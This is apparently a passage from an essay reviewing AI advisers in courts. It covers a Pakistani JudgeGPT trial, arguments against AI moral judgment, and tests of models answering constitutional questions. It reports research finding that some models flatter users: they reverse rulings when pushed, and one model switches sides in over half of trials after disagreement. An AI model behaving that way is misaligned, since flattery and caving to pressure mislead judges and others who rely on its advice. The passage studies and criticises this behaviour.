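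### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

In those three cases, a handful of judges volunteered accounts of what they did. Much more evidence comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built the JudgeGPT assistant with the country's judiciary and tested it on 1,559 volunteers, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, in 118 district courts.

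JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which have since been replaced by newer models. When a judge typed a question, a search program picked the ten most relevant passages from about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and added them to the prompt. The answer came with footnotes that the judge could open and check.

The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Extra prompts per judge, compared with the control group |
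|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | About 212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | About 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | |

Each course had six lectures. Judges with access to JudgeGPT who did not take the targeted course used it little, but both groups with the tool came to support AI in their work slightly more than the control group did.

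The main result is that JudgeGPT with targeted training raised the number of resolved cases by 6.3%. Mehmood and colleagues estimated this by comparing districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted course in March 2024. They could not compare the three groups because court statistics were available only for whole districts and only up to the end of 2024, before the generic training and control groups started in February 2025. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had received both, they estimate that judges resolved 1,848 more cases in a year, against an average of about 29,200. The judges did not report working longer hours.

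The estimate is less secure than one from a direct comparison of randomly chosen groups. It can't separate the tool's effect from the course's, because every judge who counted towards it had both. A district's share also depended on how many of its judges had volunteered, which the researchers did not control. The summary statistics list a district with a share of 48, although a share can't be more than 1. If that is not a misprint, a few odd districts may have strongly influenced the result. The estimate did stay positive when the researchers left out each region of the country in turn.

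Faster work did not lead to more appeals. The appeal rate was about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and it fell by less than 1% in districts with more trained judges, a change too small and uncertain to mean much. These appeals went to other judges within the district courts. It will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

The researchers measured writing quality by having a newer model, GPT-5-mini, compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the courses. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. The comparison covered only 259 judges, and the statistical evidence for an improvement is weak. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers also rated 90 of the pairs. They agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%). The opinions did not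 become noticeably longer or harder to read, and the researchers found no sign that their wording became more biased about gender or religion.

None of these measures shows whether the judges handled contested value questions any better. Pakistani trial judges face such questions when they decide on bail or family matters. A judge could refuse bail too readily and still write clear rulings that follow precedent correctly. If the defendants were too poor to appeal, the judge would also look efficient in the statistics.

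### What the judges asked for

The chat logs are more informative about advice than the case statistics, because they show what judges asked a model for when they chose the task themselves. About 40% of the average judge's conversations were general questions about the law, such as whether someone must appear in person to file a family suit. Another 17% were requests to improve the judge's own text, 15% were for new text, and 12% were searches for statutes or precedents.

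Well over a thousand judges had access to the model, but they rarely used it as a critic. Requests to criticize legal reasoning made up 1.5% of conversations. When the researchers sorted the same conversations by the role the judge gave the model, fewer than 4% were requests for feedback on the judge's own draft or thinking.

The judges were more willing to hand over the decision. In about 8% of conversations, the judge set out the facts and asked how to rule. In one case, a man claimed a share of a business that he said had belonged to his late father, but his brother claimed to have started it himself. The judge entered both accounts and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" By the researchers' broader count, judges gave the model a substantial part of their work in about a fifth of prompts, such as supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little guidance. The logs don't record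 how carefully judges reviewed the model's answers, so the model may have only advised in some of these exchanges and effectively made the decision in others.

The targeted course led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarizing text and less for open-ended legal questions than the generic course did. The teachers had warned them that questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent are the most likely to produce invented answers, and checking such answers takes time. A judge who pastes in a ruling and asks for a summary can check the summary against the ruling.

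This training was sensible for busy courts, but it steers judges away from the conversations Cox has in mind. The question of what makes a punishment cruel is very open-ended, and no source will confirm the answer. Still, the course shows that judges' habits can change in three weeks. A different course could teach them to ask AI for the best case against their view before they rule. A study could then record how often they changed their minds and whether they could give good reasons.

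### How far a model resembles a law clerk

A common objection to AI advisers, similar to the worry about summaries, is that a judge given four arguments about a punishment may never think of a fifth. The model may also favor one side, and Re cites an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated model's help shifted their own views.

Defenders of AI advisers usually reply that judges have never chosen from a neutral list of options. Lawyers write briefs to make some options look natural and others absurd. Precedents rule out many answers before a case begins. Law clerks draft the great majority of American judicial opinions, and Re compares a judge's chambers to an artist's studio, where the master supervises the apprentices and signs the painting. If a judge may sign an opinion that her clerk drafted, it is hard to see why she shouldn't read a model's objections to her own draft.

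The reply shows that outside influence alone is not enough to condemn a source of advice, but not that the influence is harmless. Clerks, word processors and legal databases all changed the courts. Re notes that Supreme Court justices with clerks and laptops have tended to produce longer opinions, with more citations, that are more like one another. AI advisers could have similar effects that nobody chose in advance.

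The other side can answer a brief, and anyone can read and criticize a precedent. A model's advice lacks these checks. It is private, like a clerk's, so a clerk is the fairest comparison. In some tasks, the judge can easily check the advice of either one. If a clerk or a model finds a contradiction between pages 4 and 11 of a draft, she can read those pages herself.

The comparison between an AI adviser and a law clerk is weaker when the advice concerns values, because the judge then needs to know her adviser's outlook. She has interviewed her clerk and has a fair idea of the clerk's views. Antonin Scalia sometimes hired a liberal "counterclerk" to argue with him. A judge can instruct a model to play that part, but she knows much less about what it tends to leave out. The model may also give in too easily, as the models in Coan and Surden's test did, and Cox worries that a flattering model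 could leave a judge dangerously overconfident. Clerks also have reason to flatter, since they will want a reference, but a stubborn clerk can keep disagreeing for weeks. Re expects clerks to push back less once they know the judge can turn to a machine that does as it is asked.

A clerk's blind spot affects one judge, usually for a year or two before a different clerk arrives. If thousands of judges consult the same AI model, an argument it tends to omit could be missing from all their courtrooms at once.

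Clerks work for the court and must keep its secrets, whereas a chatbot usually belongs to a private company. Howard, concurring in *Ross*, raised the concern that a judge's confidential thinking could leak before the decision. Cox adds that consulting a chatbot might look like an ex parte communication, a private exchange about a case that the parties have no chance to answer.

A model has one advantage over any clerk, which Newsom used in *Deleon*. A judge can ask it the same question thirty times, or describe the case again with the parties' positions reversed, and see whether the advice changes. A clerk would remember the first answer and probably stick to it. If the model's view of a punishment depends on which side the judge describes first, she learns within a few minutes not to rely on it.

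When judges notice a point that neither side has argued, they already put it to the parties and invite a response. They could do the same when a model raises an objection that might change the result, by sending it to both lawyers before ruling. The lawyers could then supply any further argument.

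## The case for keeping AI out of moral judgment

Some people think a machine should have no part in deciding whether a punishment is cruel, however good its suggestions are. Their concern remains even if the judge sends a model's objection to both lawyers so that they can answer it. Most of their arguments count more against AI that makes decisions than against AI that only gives advice.

### The same words from a machine

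In 2023 Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, said he had asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and had put the summary in a judgment. He had been about to write much the same paragraph himself, and he called the tool "jolly useful". Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, opens with this story and asks whether machine-produced text can be law in the full sense, even if a human judge would have written the same words.

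Whether a person or a machine does the work may matter more in law than in most jobs, because law's authority may depend on people arguing with one another, listening and giving reasons. If a robot surgeon removes a tumour cleanly, the patient has what she came for. Avery imagines a woman who contests a fine in a small-claims court. A program could take down her statement, apply the rules perfectly and print a correct decision, but she was promised a hearing in which somebody would listen, explain how her arguments counted and stand behind the reasons. This is partly an argument from dignity, since a court that answers her treats her as someone it owes an answer. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whose work Avery discusses, fears that courts could make fewer errors through automation and still lose their legitimacy.

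Avery also draws on the philosopher W.B. Gallie, who held that people settle the meaning of words like "justice" and "democracy" only provisionally, by continuing to argue about them. If "cruel" is such a word, Warren and Frankfurter were helping to shape its meaning rather than looking for a definition that already existed, and a machine that supplied Warren's opinion ready-made would have cut their argument short. Van Grunsven (2026) raises a related concern in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*. She argues that modern law can help people perceive moral matters they had overlooked, and that AI developments disrupt this. Warren's "evolving standards of decency" seem to depend on somebody noticing that a familiar penalty has become intolerable.

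One objection is that legal institutions already rely on impersonal procedures. The US Supreme Court turns away most petitions without explanation. Avery mentions German courts where systems called OLGA and Frauke sort cases, extract facts and assemble draft judgments. A statute automatically took Albert Trop's citizenship once a court-martial had convicted and dishonorably discharged him, so no official had to consider whether he should become stateless. If these procedures count as law, law doesn't need a person to deliberate over every decision.

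Defenders of deliberation can answer that people deliberated earlier, when Congress passed the statute. That seems right, but it would also allow a legislature to deliberate about a machine and then adopt it for parking fines. The argument still holds for a word like "cruel", because the legislators left that deliberation to a later court.

### Avery's experiments

The legal philosopher Donald Regan wrote that law has a "halo", meaning that people feel it has a moral claim on their respect. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) reports a survey and two experiments on whether this halo fades when AI helps to make the law.

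In the work on courts, participants read about a dispute over what a statute allowed people to do in a public park. The court relied solely on its own deliberation in one version, used AI to research the legal issues in another, and in the third left both research and drafting to AI and only approved the result. The text of the ruling was the same in all three versions. The halo measure covered the ruling's moral authority, its power to shape people's moral beliefs, and how well it signalled what society finds acceptable.

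All three ratings were significantly lower when AI had done the research and drafting. Using AI only for research also lowered the ratings, though by less, and an experiment with statutes produced the same order. The 2025 article calls this answer "clear and unequivocal". Avery is more careful in the later essay and acknowledges that the studies are few and their samples small. The essay gives the order of the ratings but not how far apart they were, which a court would want to know before giving up a useful research tool.

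The result for AI research matters most to anyone who wants AI as an adviser, but it is also the least certain. The court in the first version had no help, so participants may have marked down the second court for using an assistant at all, rather than for using AI. A study in Kenya by Flanagan, Almeida, Chen and Gitahi, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, avoided this problem by comparing an AI assistant with a human one. In a nationally representative survey, Kenyans saw judges who relied on computer-generated research as no less legitimate than judges who relied on research by a human clerk.

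In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People generally see a machine's decisions as less fair than a human's. In these experiments, the gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

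Their warning helps show why a fall in perceived authority does not prove a fall in deserved authority. If a cursory review by an official restores people's confidence, they are responding to something other than the quality of the deliberation. People can also have bad reasons for withholding respect. In 1958, for example, many Americans would probably have given an opinion less weight if they had known a woman wrote it.

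Avery compares law to two identical apples, one of which gives people no sense that it is food, and suggests that a reasonable observer might conclude that this one isn't an apple. The comparison works better for law than for fruit. That apple could still feed someone, but law exists partly to tell people what their society will accept, and a ruling that nobody respects does this badly. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) also cites earlier research showing that people obey the law partly because they see it as procedurally just. Courts therefore have a practical reason to care about Avery's ratings, whether or not the people who gave them were right.

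Trust ratings may change as people get used to AI. Avery considers the objection that courts have adopted AI without any measurable decline in public trust, and replies that adoption is still at an early stage and often hidden. Stated distrust is also a poor guide to behaviour. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies, with more than 2,600 participants, in which people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, particularly when the AI gave utilitarian advice, which favours whatever does the most good overall. But in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants who rated human advisers as more trustworthy were equally persuaded by language models in everyday dilemmas. In *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), participants rated ChatGPT-4's moral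 answers as more virtuous and trustworthy than those of undergraduates, although they could tell which were which. People following AI moral advice they say they distrust may therefore be a greater risk for courts than people rejecting it.

### Someone who can own the judgment

Another argument for exclusion, which doesn't depend on public opinion, is that moral judgment has to come from somebody who can say "I decided this, for these reasons" and mean it.

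Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, imagines a program that predicts court rulings better than the best lawyer. A carmaker could use it when deciding how a self-driving car should behave if every option will kill someone. If the company only wants to avoid paying damages, it only needs to predict what courts will do. But if it thinks it has a moral duty to follow the law, it needs to know which of several plausible readings of the law is right. Davis argues that choosing among them takes moral judgment, so humans may still be needed however good the predictions become.

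Davis (2019) suggests in *Artificial Wisdom?*, without claiming to prove it, that a machine might never be capable of moral judgment. The argument is that legal practice needs moral judgment, which needs a first-person perspective, the experience of being someone who has to decide. Science describes the world from outside and seems unable to capture this perspective, so AI, as a product of science, may lack it.

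Avery connects the argument with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside think he understands the language, but he is only matching shapes. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. On this view, a model that writes "this punishment is cruel" has produced the right symbols without making a moral judgment.

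The last step in Davis's argument is the weakest. Scientists haven't explained the first-person perspective in human brains either, yet humans have one, so failing to find one in a machine can't show that the machine lacks it. Nobody has shown that current models have one, so the question remains open, and a court should hardly base its rules on the answer.

A more practical version of the argument doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. Owning a judgment partly means being open to criticism and changing one's mind for good reasons. The models Coan and Surden tested reversed themselves whenever they were given a counterargument, which looks more like giving in than being persuaded. A newer model might not reverse itself so easily, but it would still lack the reputation and conscience that a judge puts at stake when she signs an opinion.

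This argument applies to a judge only if she adopts a model's answer without thinking it through. If she reads a model's objection, thinks it over and finds it sound, she can make that reason her own, as she could with one she found in a book.

### The weight on a juror

The demand that someone take responsibility for the judgment is perhaps most persuasive in a criminal trial. Jurors who convict a defendant condemn him on behalf of the community, as well as estimating how likely it is that he committed the crime. Some people think jurors must themselves bear the weight of condemning him. Avery cites a related argument by the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who hold that in a democracy whoever passes judgment should also be subject to judgment. A program could not meet this condition because, unlike a juror, it could never be a defendant.

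American law already protects jurors' sense of responsibility in one setting, death penalty sentencing. A Mississippi prosecutor once told jurors who were considering a death sentence that their decision would not be final, because the state's supreme court would review it. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the US Supreme Court threw out the death sentence because the jurors might have believed that the responsibility lay elsewhere. An AI recommendation to convict could similarly make jurors feel less responsible for their verdict. Avery cites a 2025 study by Salatino and colleagues as evidence that people tend to defer to AI in morally complex decisions and feel less responsible as a result.

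Jurors already share the burden of reaching a verdict. There are usually twelve of them, a judge explains the law, and an expert may tell them how unlikely a chance DNA match would be. But the expert speaks about one piece of evidence and leaves the jurors to decide what it proves, while a program that recommended a verdict would be doing the jurors' job.

Jurors can feel the burden of deciding a verdict and still get it wrong. An innocent man would rather be acquitted by a program than convicted by twelve people who agonized over the verdict. That is a good reason to let AI look for mistakes, which it can do without lightening the jurors' burden. If a model finds a gap in the prosecution's timeline and the defence presents it to the jury, the jurors have more to consider before they convict.

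### Reasons the losing side can accept

People on the losing side of a decision need some reason to accept it, even if those who made it agonized over it. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) apply this demand to AI, arguing that everyone an AI system affects should have good reason to accept its outputs. This is hardest to achieve when an output is morally controversial, because reasonable people will still disagree about it after hearing all the arguments.

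People who disagree with an AI system's answer to a moral question might accept it for two kinds of reason. An epistemic reason is a reason to think the answer is correct, such as a doctor's record of accurate diagnoses. A political reason is a reason to go along with an answer one thinks is wrong, such as having lost a fair vote. Schuster and Kilov argue that none of the three main methods of giving AI systems their values provides either kind of reason.

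Developers who use crowdsourcing ask many people about moral dilemmas and build the pattern of their replies into the system. The replies show which view is popular, but popularity is weak evidence of truth on a question that still divides informed people. A survey also differs from an election, because the respondents had no authority to decide for anybody else and the minority had no chance to campaign.

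Developers who use human feedback train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies write the instructions that the raters follow, and don't choose the raters for their moral insight. A deserter facing the loss of his citizenship has no special reason to think the raters are right about whether that punishment is cruel, and he can't vote them out.

A developer can write a constitution for an AI, setting out principles and training the model to criticize and revise its answers against them. The public may be able to read the principles, which is an improvement. But almost everyone can accept a principle like "avoid cruelty" only because it leaves open whether Trop's punishment was cruel. If the developer makes it specific enough to settle his case, reasonable people will reject it. They can also ask what right a company has to settle the matter for them.

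Courts, too, often fail to give epistemic reasons for accepting their decisions. Frankfurter lost by one vote and had little reason to think that Warren had better moral judgment, but he had a political reason to accept the result, because the justices held their offices lawfully and had followed a procedure that both sides recognized. The clearest deficiency of an AI decider is therefore its lack of political standing, which a legislature could conceivably provide by enacting the principles for a court's model. Schuster and Kilov treat reasonable disagreement as an unsolved problem for AI safety, which leaves room for such a solution.

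An AI adviser needs no political standing of its own as long as the judge makes the decision herself, because the losing side can accept the ruling on the authority of her office. If she merely passes on the model's answer, the losing side no longer has that reason to accept the ruling.

### A choice that looks like a finding

A judge who mistakes a model's view for a fact about language may unknowingly pass that view on. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) argues that using models to discover the ordinary meaning of legal words disguises the judge's choice as a finding.

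A well-known legal puzzle concerns a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park". One dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of carrying something, which would cover a baby stroller. Someone who knows what people do in parks would probably say that the sign doesn't apply to strollers. A judge must decide how much of this context to consider, and that decision may settle the case. Asking an AI model doesn't avoid the problem, because its answer depends on the context the judge gives it.

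In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), two textualist justices reached opposite conclusions on whether a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. Neil Gorsuch said it did, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men is punishing something it would accept in a woman. Samuel Alito said that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood the law that way. They disagreed about whether the attitudes of 1964 were part of the relevant context, and Pruss and Allen argue that no empirical method could settle that.

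Supporters of the method have tried to check it against real people. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tested different prompts about vehicles against an earlier survey of 2,800 English speakers and found one that reproduced the results fairly well. Pruss and Allen object that Engel and McAdams chose the right answers first and then engineered the questions to match. This is a little harsh, since people also calibrate thermometers against known values. A better test would be to see whether the prompt also predicts survey answers about words they hadn't used to develop it. Even then, leading textualists, including Justice Amy Coney Barrett, describe ordinary meaning as what a hypothetical reader would understand, which a survey of real people can't test directly.

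Pruss and Allen claim that making a model more accurate would not help. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during a hearing that the most useful way to settle what a statute means might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. If a model could predict the result of that poll perfectly, a judge who simply adopted it would remove her own bias from the ruling, as she would by flipping a coin, but she would also fail in her duty to decide the case. The law does ask ordinary people on juries to decide whether a driver was careless, but jurors, unlike people answering a poll, first hear the evidence and argue with one another.

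Newsom's second experiment shows how a finding can involve a value choice. In *Deleon*, the models consistently defined "physically restrained" as requiring tangible force, which matched Newsom's own intuition about a cashier held at gunpoint. A longer prison sentence depends on the phrase, so a judge might reasonably ask whether terror can restrain a person as effectively as a rope, and whether using it deserves the same punishment. The models' definition doesn't answer those questions, even though its match with Newsom's intuition looks like independent confirmation.

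Newsom published his questions, so nobody can fairly accuse him of hiding anything. The objection also applies to older tools. Pruss and Allen describe a Florida judge who struck down a federal mask mandate in 2022 after choosing between two dictionary senses of "sanitation". They accept that the problem affects all textualist interpretation and say that AI makes it easier to see. This weakens their case against AI in particular. However, models make it quick to try one prompt after another until an answer suits the user, which Pruss and Allen call "LLM-shopping".

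Their recommendations are also milder than their title. They expect judges to use models, like dictionaries, as flawed evidence of how people speak, but say judges must never ask a model whether the parent with the stroller broke the rule. Their argument barely applies to a judge who asks a model for objections to her draft, because she isn't treating the reply as evidence.

### Human bias without AI

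Keeping AI out leaves moral judgment to people who often exercise it badly. Daniel Chen and Arnaud Philippe (2023) found that American and French judges are more lenient towards defendants on their birthdays. A defendant whose hearing falls a day later has a fair complaint, even if some may call the leniency mercy. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have swayed them. Even if first-person judgment adds something, it doesn't guarantee that people know why they decided as they did, or that they will admit it.

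Evidence of human bias is a strong argument against the idea that a decision is sound because a human made it. It is a weaker reason to give the moral question to a model, which may have biases of its own. Courts can also look for human bias without asking a model what a crime deserves. Chen and Philippe found the birthday effect by studying real decisions, and a court could check its own records every year for similar patterns.

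## Whether AI removes value choices from constitutional interpretation

A court's records may reveal that its judges are more lenient on their birthdays, but they can't establish which judge interprets the Constitution correctly. A language model looks closer than anything before it to the mechanical judge that formalists have hoped for.

### The interpretation machine

Corpus linguistics, which searches large collections of old texts to see how people used a word, was the previous candidate for removing value choices from constitutional interpretation. Supporters promised that it would make originalism more rigorous. Coan and Surden reply that people still have to pick the texts and decide what the results mean. Corpus linguistics also mostly produces statistics, whereas a judge can type a constitutional question into a language model in ordinary English and get back a polished opinion from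 a program with no political party or career.

Coan and Surden use the term "naïve view" for the idea that courts should give the best available model the Constitution, the precedents and the facts, and treat the result as more neutral than a judge's ruling. Few officials would put it so simply, but Coan and Surden have met several judges whose views were close to this.

They counter this view with a "law of conservation of judgment", which holds that people can move value judgments from one decision maker, or one stage of a decision, to another but cannot eliminate them.

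The name "conservation of judgment" slightly overstates Coan and Surden's argument. In physics, the total of a conserved quantity stays the same, but nobody can measure the total amount of value judgment in a ruling, as they admit. They give good reasons to think some value choices always remain in hard cases, but they don't show that a machine could never reduce their number. An originalist who only wants to minimize judgment could agree with nearly everything they say and still want the machine if the remaining choices were few and easy to see, so it matters where those choices are made.

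### The governor of Colorado

The Third Amendment bars the government from quartering soldiers in a house in peacetime without the owner's consent. In 2024 Coan and Surden asked two models whether the amendment would stop the governor of Colorado from moving into their house uninvited. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that it would not, because a governor isn't a soldier, though other laws probably would. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered that it would, because the amendment protects homes against any agent of the government.

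Coan and Surden do not regard either answer as simply wrong. GPT-4o's answer follows the literal word "soldier", while Claude's follows the amendment's purpose, and judges have argued for generations about which should prevail. A judge who consulted only one of the models would have received a confident answer with no sign that it depended on this disputed choice.

Part of the difference may be error, though. Claude's answer included the statement that the amendment "has been interpreted to apply to any agent of the government", but courts have rarely applied it. A judge could check how courts have used the amendment, but that would not tell her whether its purpose should prevail over its wording.

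### Choices made before the judge types anything

The developer's staff make the first choices when they pick the training text and example answers. Most companies also add hidden instructions before the user's prompt. The people making these choices may not have been thinking about the Constitution.

Some developers publish rules for their models' values, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both documents broadly favour even-handedness on disputed political and moral questions. That is a sensible policy for a chatbot, but somebody must still decide which questions count as disputed. Almost everyone would object to a model that treated slavery as an open question, and many people would object if it treated abortion as settled. Even-handedness also gives little guidance when a judge asks for a yes or no. And the published rules describe how a company wants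 its model to behave, which may differ from how the model behaves after training.

There is some evidence that models lean in particular directions. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's answers to 25 legal questions about what is reasonable, a word that usually calls for a value judgment. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less and appeared more favourable to governments and corporations. The difference between models' and people's answers was statistically significant on 19 questions and extreme on only four. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons.

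In a 2025 essay for the legal site Lawfare, Justin Curl and colleagues argued that a model is a poor source for the ordinary meaning of a law because its answers reflect subjective decisions by the company that built it. They object that judges who rely on the model give a private company some influence over what the law means.

A company can change an AI model for every courtroom at once without telling anyone. By the time Coan and Surden wrote, OpenAI had released at least five distinct versions of "GPT-4" in less than two years. Defenders can reply that private companies publish dictionaries too, and that nobody elected the editors, but a printed dictionary stays the same and both sides can consult the same text. AI companies also have cases of their own before the courts. A court could avoid silent changes by running a fixed copy of a downloadable model on its own computers, but it would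 still be using values that somebody else had trained into the model.

The judge then chooses which model to use, and her past conversations can influence its answer because some chatbots store facts about their users. Coan and Surden imagine an originalist judge whose chatbot has recorded her preference and gives her an originalist answer when she hasn't asked for one. She might mistake this repetition of her own view for independent support.

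### What the question leaves out

Even a carefully neutral question leaves some choices open. Suppose a judge asks whether the Constitution allows a state to ban something. She could presume the law is valid and require the challenger to show otherwise, or presume liberty and require the state to justify the ban. She also has to decide how clear the Constitution's meaning must be before it settles the matter. Lawyers disagree about both questions, and the result may depend on how they are answered. If her prompt doesn't address them, the model's answer will still rest on some position about each, and she may never learn what it was.

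She could ask the model to frame the question, perhaps from the two sides' briefs, but she would have to decide how to word that request and whether to include the Supreme Court's rules for framing questions. Coan and Surden note that she could even ask the model for advice on this. Each time she delegates a choice to the model, she has to make another one herself.

### Abortion and affirmative action

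Coan and Surden illustrated the problem in mid-2024 with a simulation using GPT-4, through ChatGPT, and Claude 3 Opus, both since replaced. They asked each model to act as a Supreme Court justice and write a three-page opinion on each of two questions the court had recently decided.

The first question, from *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), was whether every ban on elective abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, is unconstitutional. The second, from *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), was whether the court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), which had let universities consider race in admissions. The real court upheld a pre-viability ban in the first case and ruled against race-conscious admissions in the second.

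Coan and Surden wrote four versions of the prompt. One named no interpretive method. Another asked for the liberal approach of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, who thought the Constitution's meaning should develop with society. A third asked for originalism in a single phrase. The last described originalism at length, adding that the original meaning is often unclear and that a judge may then turn to precedent, prudence and moral reasoning. The two models gave the same answers throughout:

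| Method named in the prompt | Are all bans before viability unconstitutional? | Should the court overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Liberal, evolving meaning | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes (but see below) |

Both prompts in the originalist rows asked for originalism, but the models gave opposite answers on abortion, which should trouble anyone who wants an impartial machine. Under the long prompt, an original meaning counted as clear only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognized it. That figure follows the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who has suggested a threshold between 60% and 90%. A judge who told a model to be an originalist would therefore still have to choose a threshold, or let the model's answer depend on one she never saw.

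The change on abortion is clear, but the effect on affirmative action is less certain because Coan and Surden report it inconsistently. In their table, both models vote to overrule *Grutter* under the long description, but in their discussion, the models follow precedent on both questions.

Given the short originalist prompt, both models concluded that affirmative action doesn't fit the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. This was surprising because, according to Coan and Surden, there is a fairly strong consensus among scholars that it does. Coan and Surden suggest that originalism and political conservatism may often appear together in the training text, so that a request for one brings in the other. If so, the prompt introduced political views even though it was meant to keep them out. Another possible explanation is that the models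 learned from the real decisions, both of which came out before the simulation.

When the prompt named no method, both models followed the precedents then in force. Coan and Surden attribute this to the fact that language models predict text from what people have already written. They probably also influenced the result by asking for answers based on the law as of 1 June 2022, about three weeks before the court overturned its abortion precedents.

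Coan and Surden say that this was "not a robust experiment". A better one would have given the models the parties' briefs and run hundreds or thousands of queries with different wordings. Still, the abortion answers are enough to show that two descriptions of the same method can lead to opposite results, though not how often this happens.

### When to stop asking

The judge must also decide whether to accept the answer. Coan and Surden followed each opinion with standard arguments for the other side. For instance, when ChatGPT answered that all the abortion bans were unconstitutional, they pointed out that the Constitution never mentions abortion and that states widely outlawed it when the Fourteenth Amendment was adopted. Both models reversed their answers to both questions under all four prompts.

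A judge who asked the AI one follow-up question would reach the opposite ruling from a judge who stopped after the first answer, so neither could say that the AI had decided the case. A judge could limit the follow-up to arguments in the parties' briefs, but Coan and Surden consider that as arbitrary as stopping at the first answer.

The test doesn't separate persuasion from obedience very well. The follow-up gave arguments for only one side and ended by telling the model to "rewrite your decision". A model trained to follow instructions might take that as a request for a different decision.

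Newer models change their answers less often when challenged, at least in some settings. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models on 15 appeals that had split judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland. They first asked each model to decide a case from the facts and the legal question, then gave it an argument for the opposite result, written by GPT-5.1. In one version the argument came in a new conversation, and in the other it followed the model's first answer. The table shows how often three of the largest models changed sides. The ranges cover two settings for how much each model reasons before it answers.

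| Model | Argument in a fresh conversation | Argument after its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |

These models date from late 2025 and early 2026. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look far steadier than the models of 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also steady, except when someone disagreed with its earlier answer. It then changed sides more than half the time, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. Some smaller models changed sides in more than 80% of trials. Coan and Surden's result therefore no longer describes the best models, but a judge who argues with a chatbot still needs to know which model she is using.

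The lowest number isn't obviously the best. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge who can never be persuaded is a bad judge, and so is one who agrees with whoever spoke last. Nobody knows how often a good argument should change the result in cases that divided experienced judges.

No theory of judging gives any weight to the order of the arguments. Yet when Suttle and Lillis supplied arguments for both sides and then reversed their order, the same three large models changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials, and the worst of the small models did so in 58%. Without any arguments, the three large models had returned their usual answer 89% to 97% of the time, so random variation probably explains only part of the change. A court that used one of these models would have to decide which side's argument to put first.

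### Tests on the meaning of words

Most of the other experiments concern the ordinary meaning of words, which is a narrower subject than values. They still matter here because textualists and originalists base much of their argument on ordinary meaning. If AI could establish that meaning reliably, judges would have less to decide for themselves.

Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 or earlier on 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, Belinda's policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. The researchers asked whether the policy covers the loss, using nine wordings that differed only in form. For example, they reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or asked whether the model disagreed that she was covered.

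Pairing each of 15 models with each of 138 disputes gave 2,070 pairs. The model gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only nine of those pairs. Three models gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so their answers to it are no guide to deciding any particular dispute.

The figure of nine out of 2,070 overstates the problem for a judge with a good model. Many of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them to test Judge Newsom's suggestion that exposure to vast amounts of text makes a model a good guide to ordinary usage. Some of the wordings are also hard for people, such as one that asks whether they disagree that somebody is not covered. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. That is much better, but still not good enough if the policyholder's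 lawyer can choose the wording.

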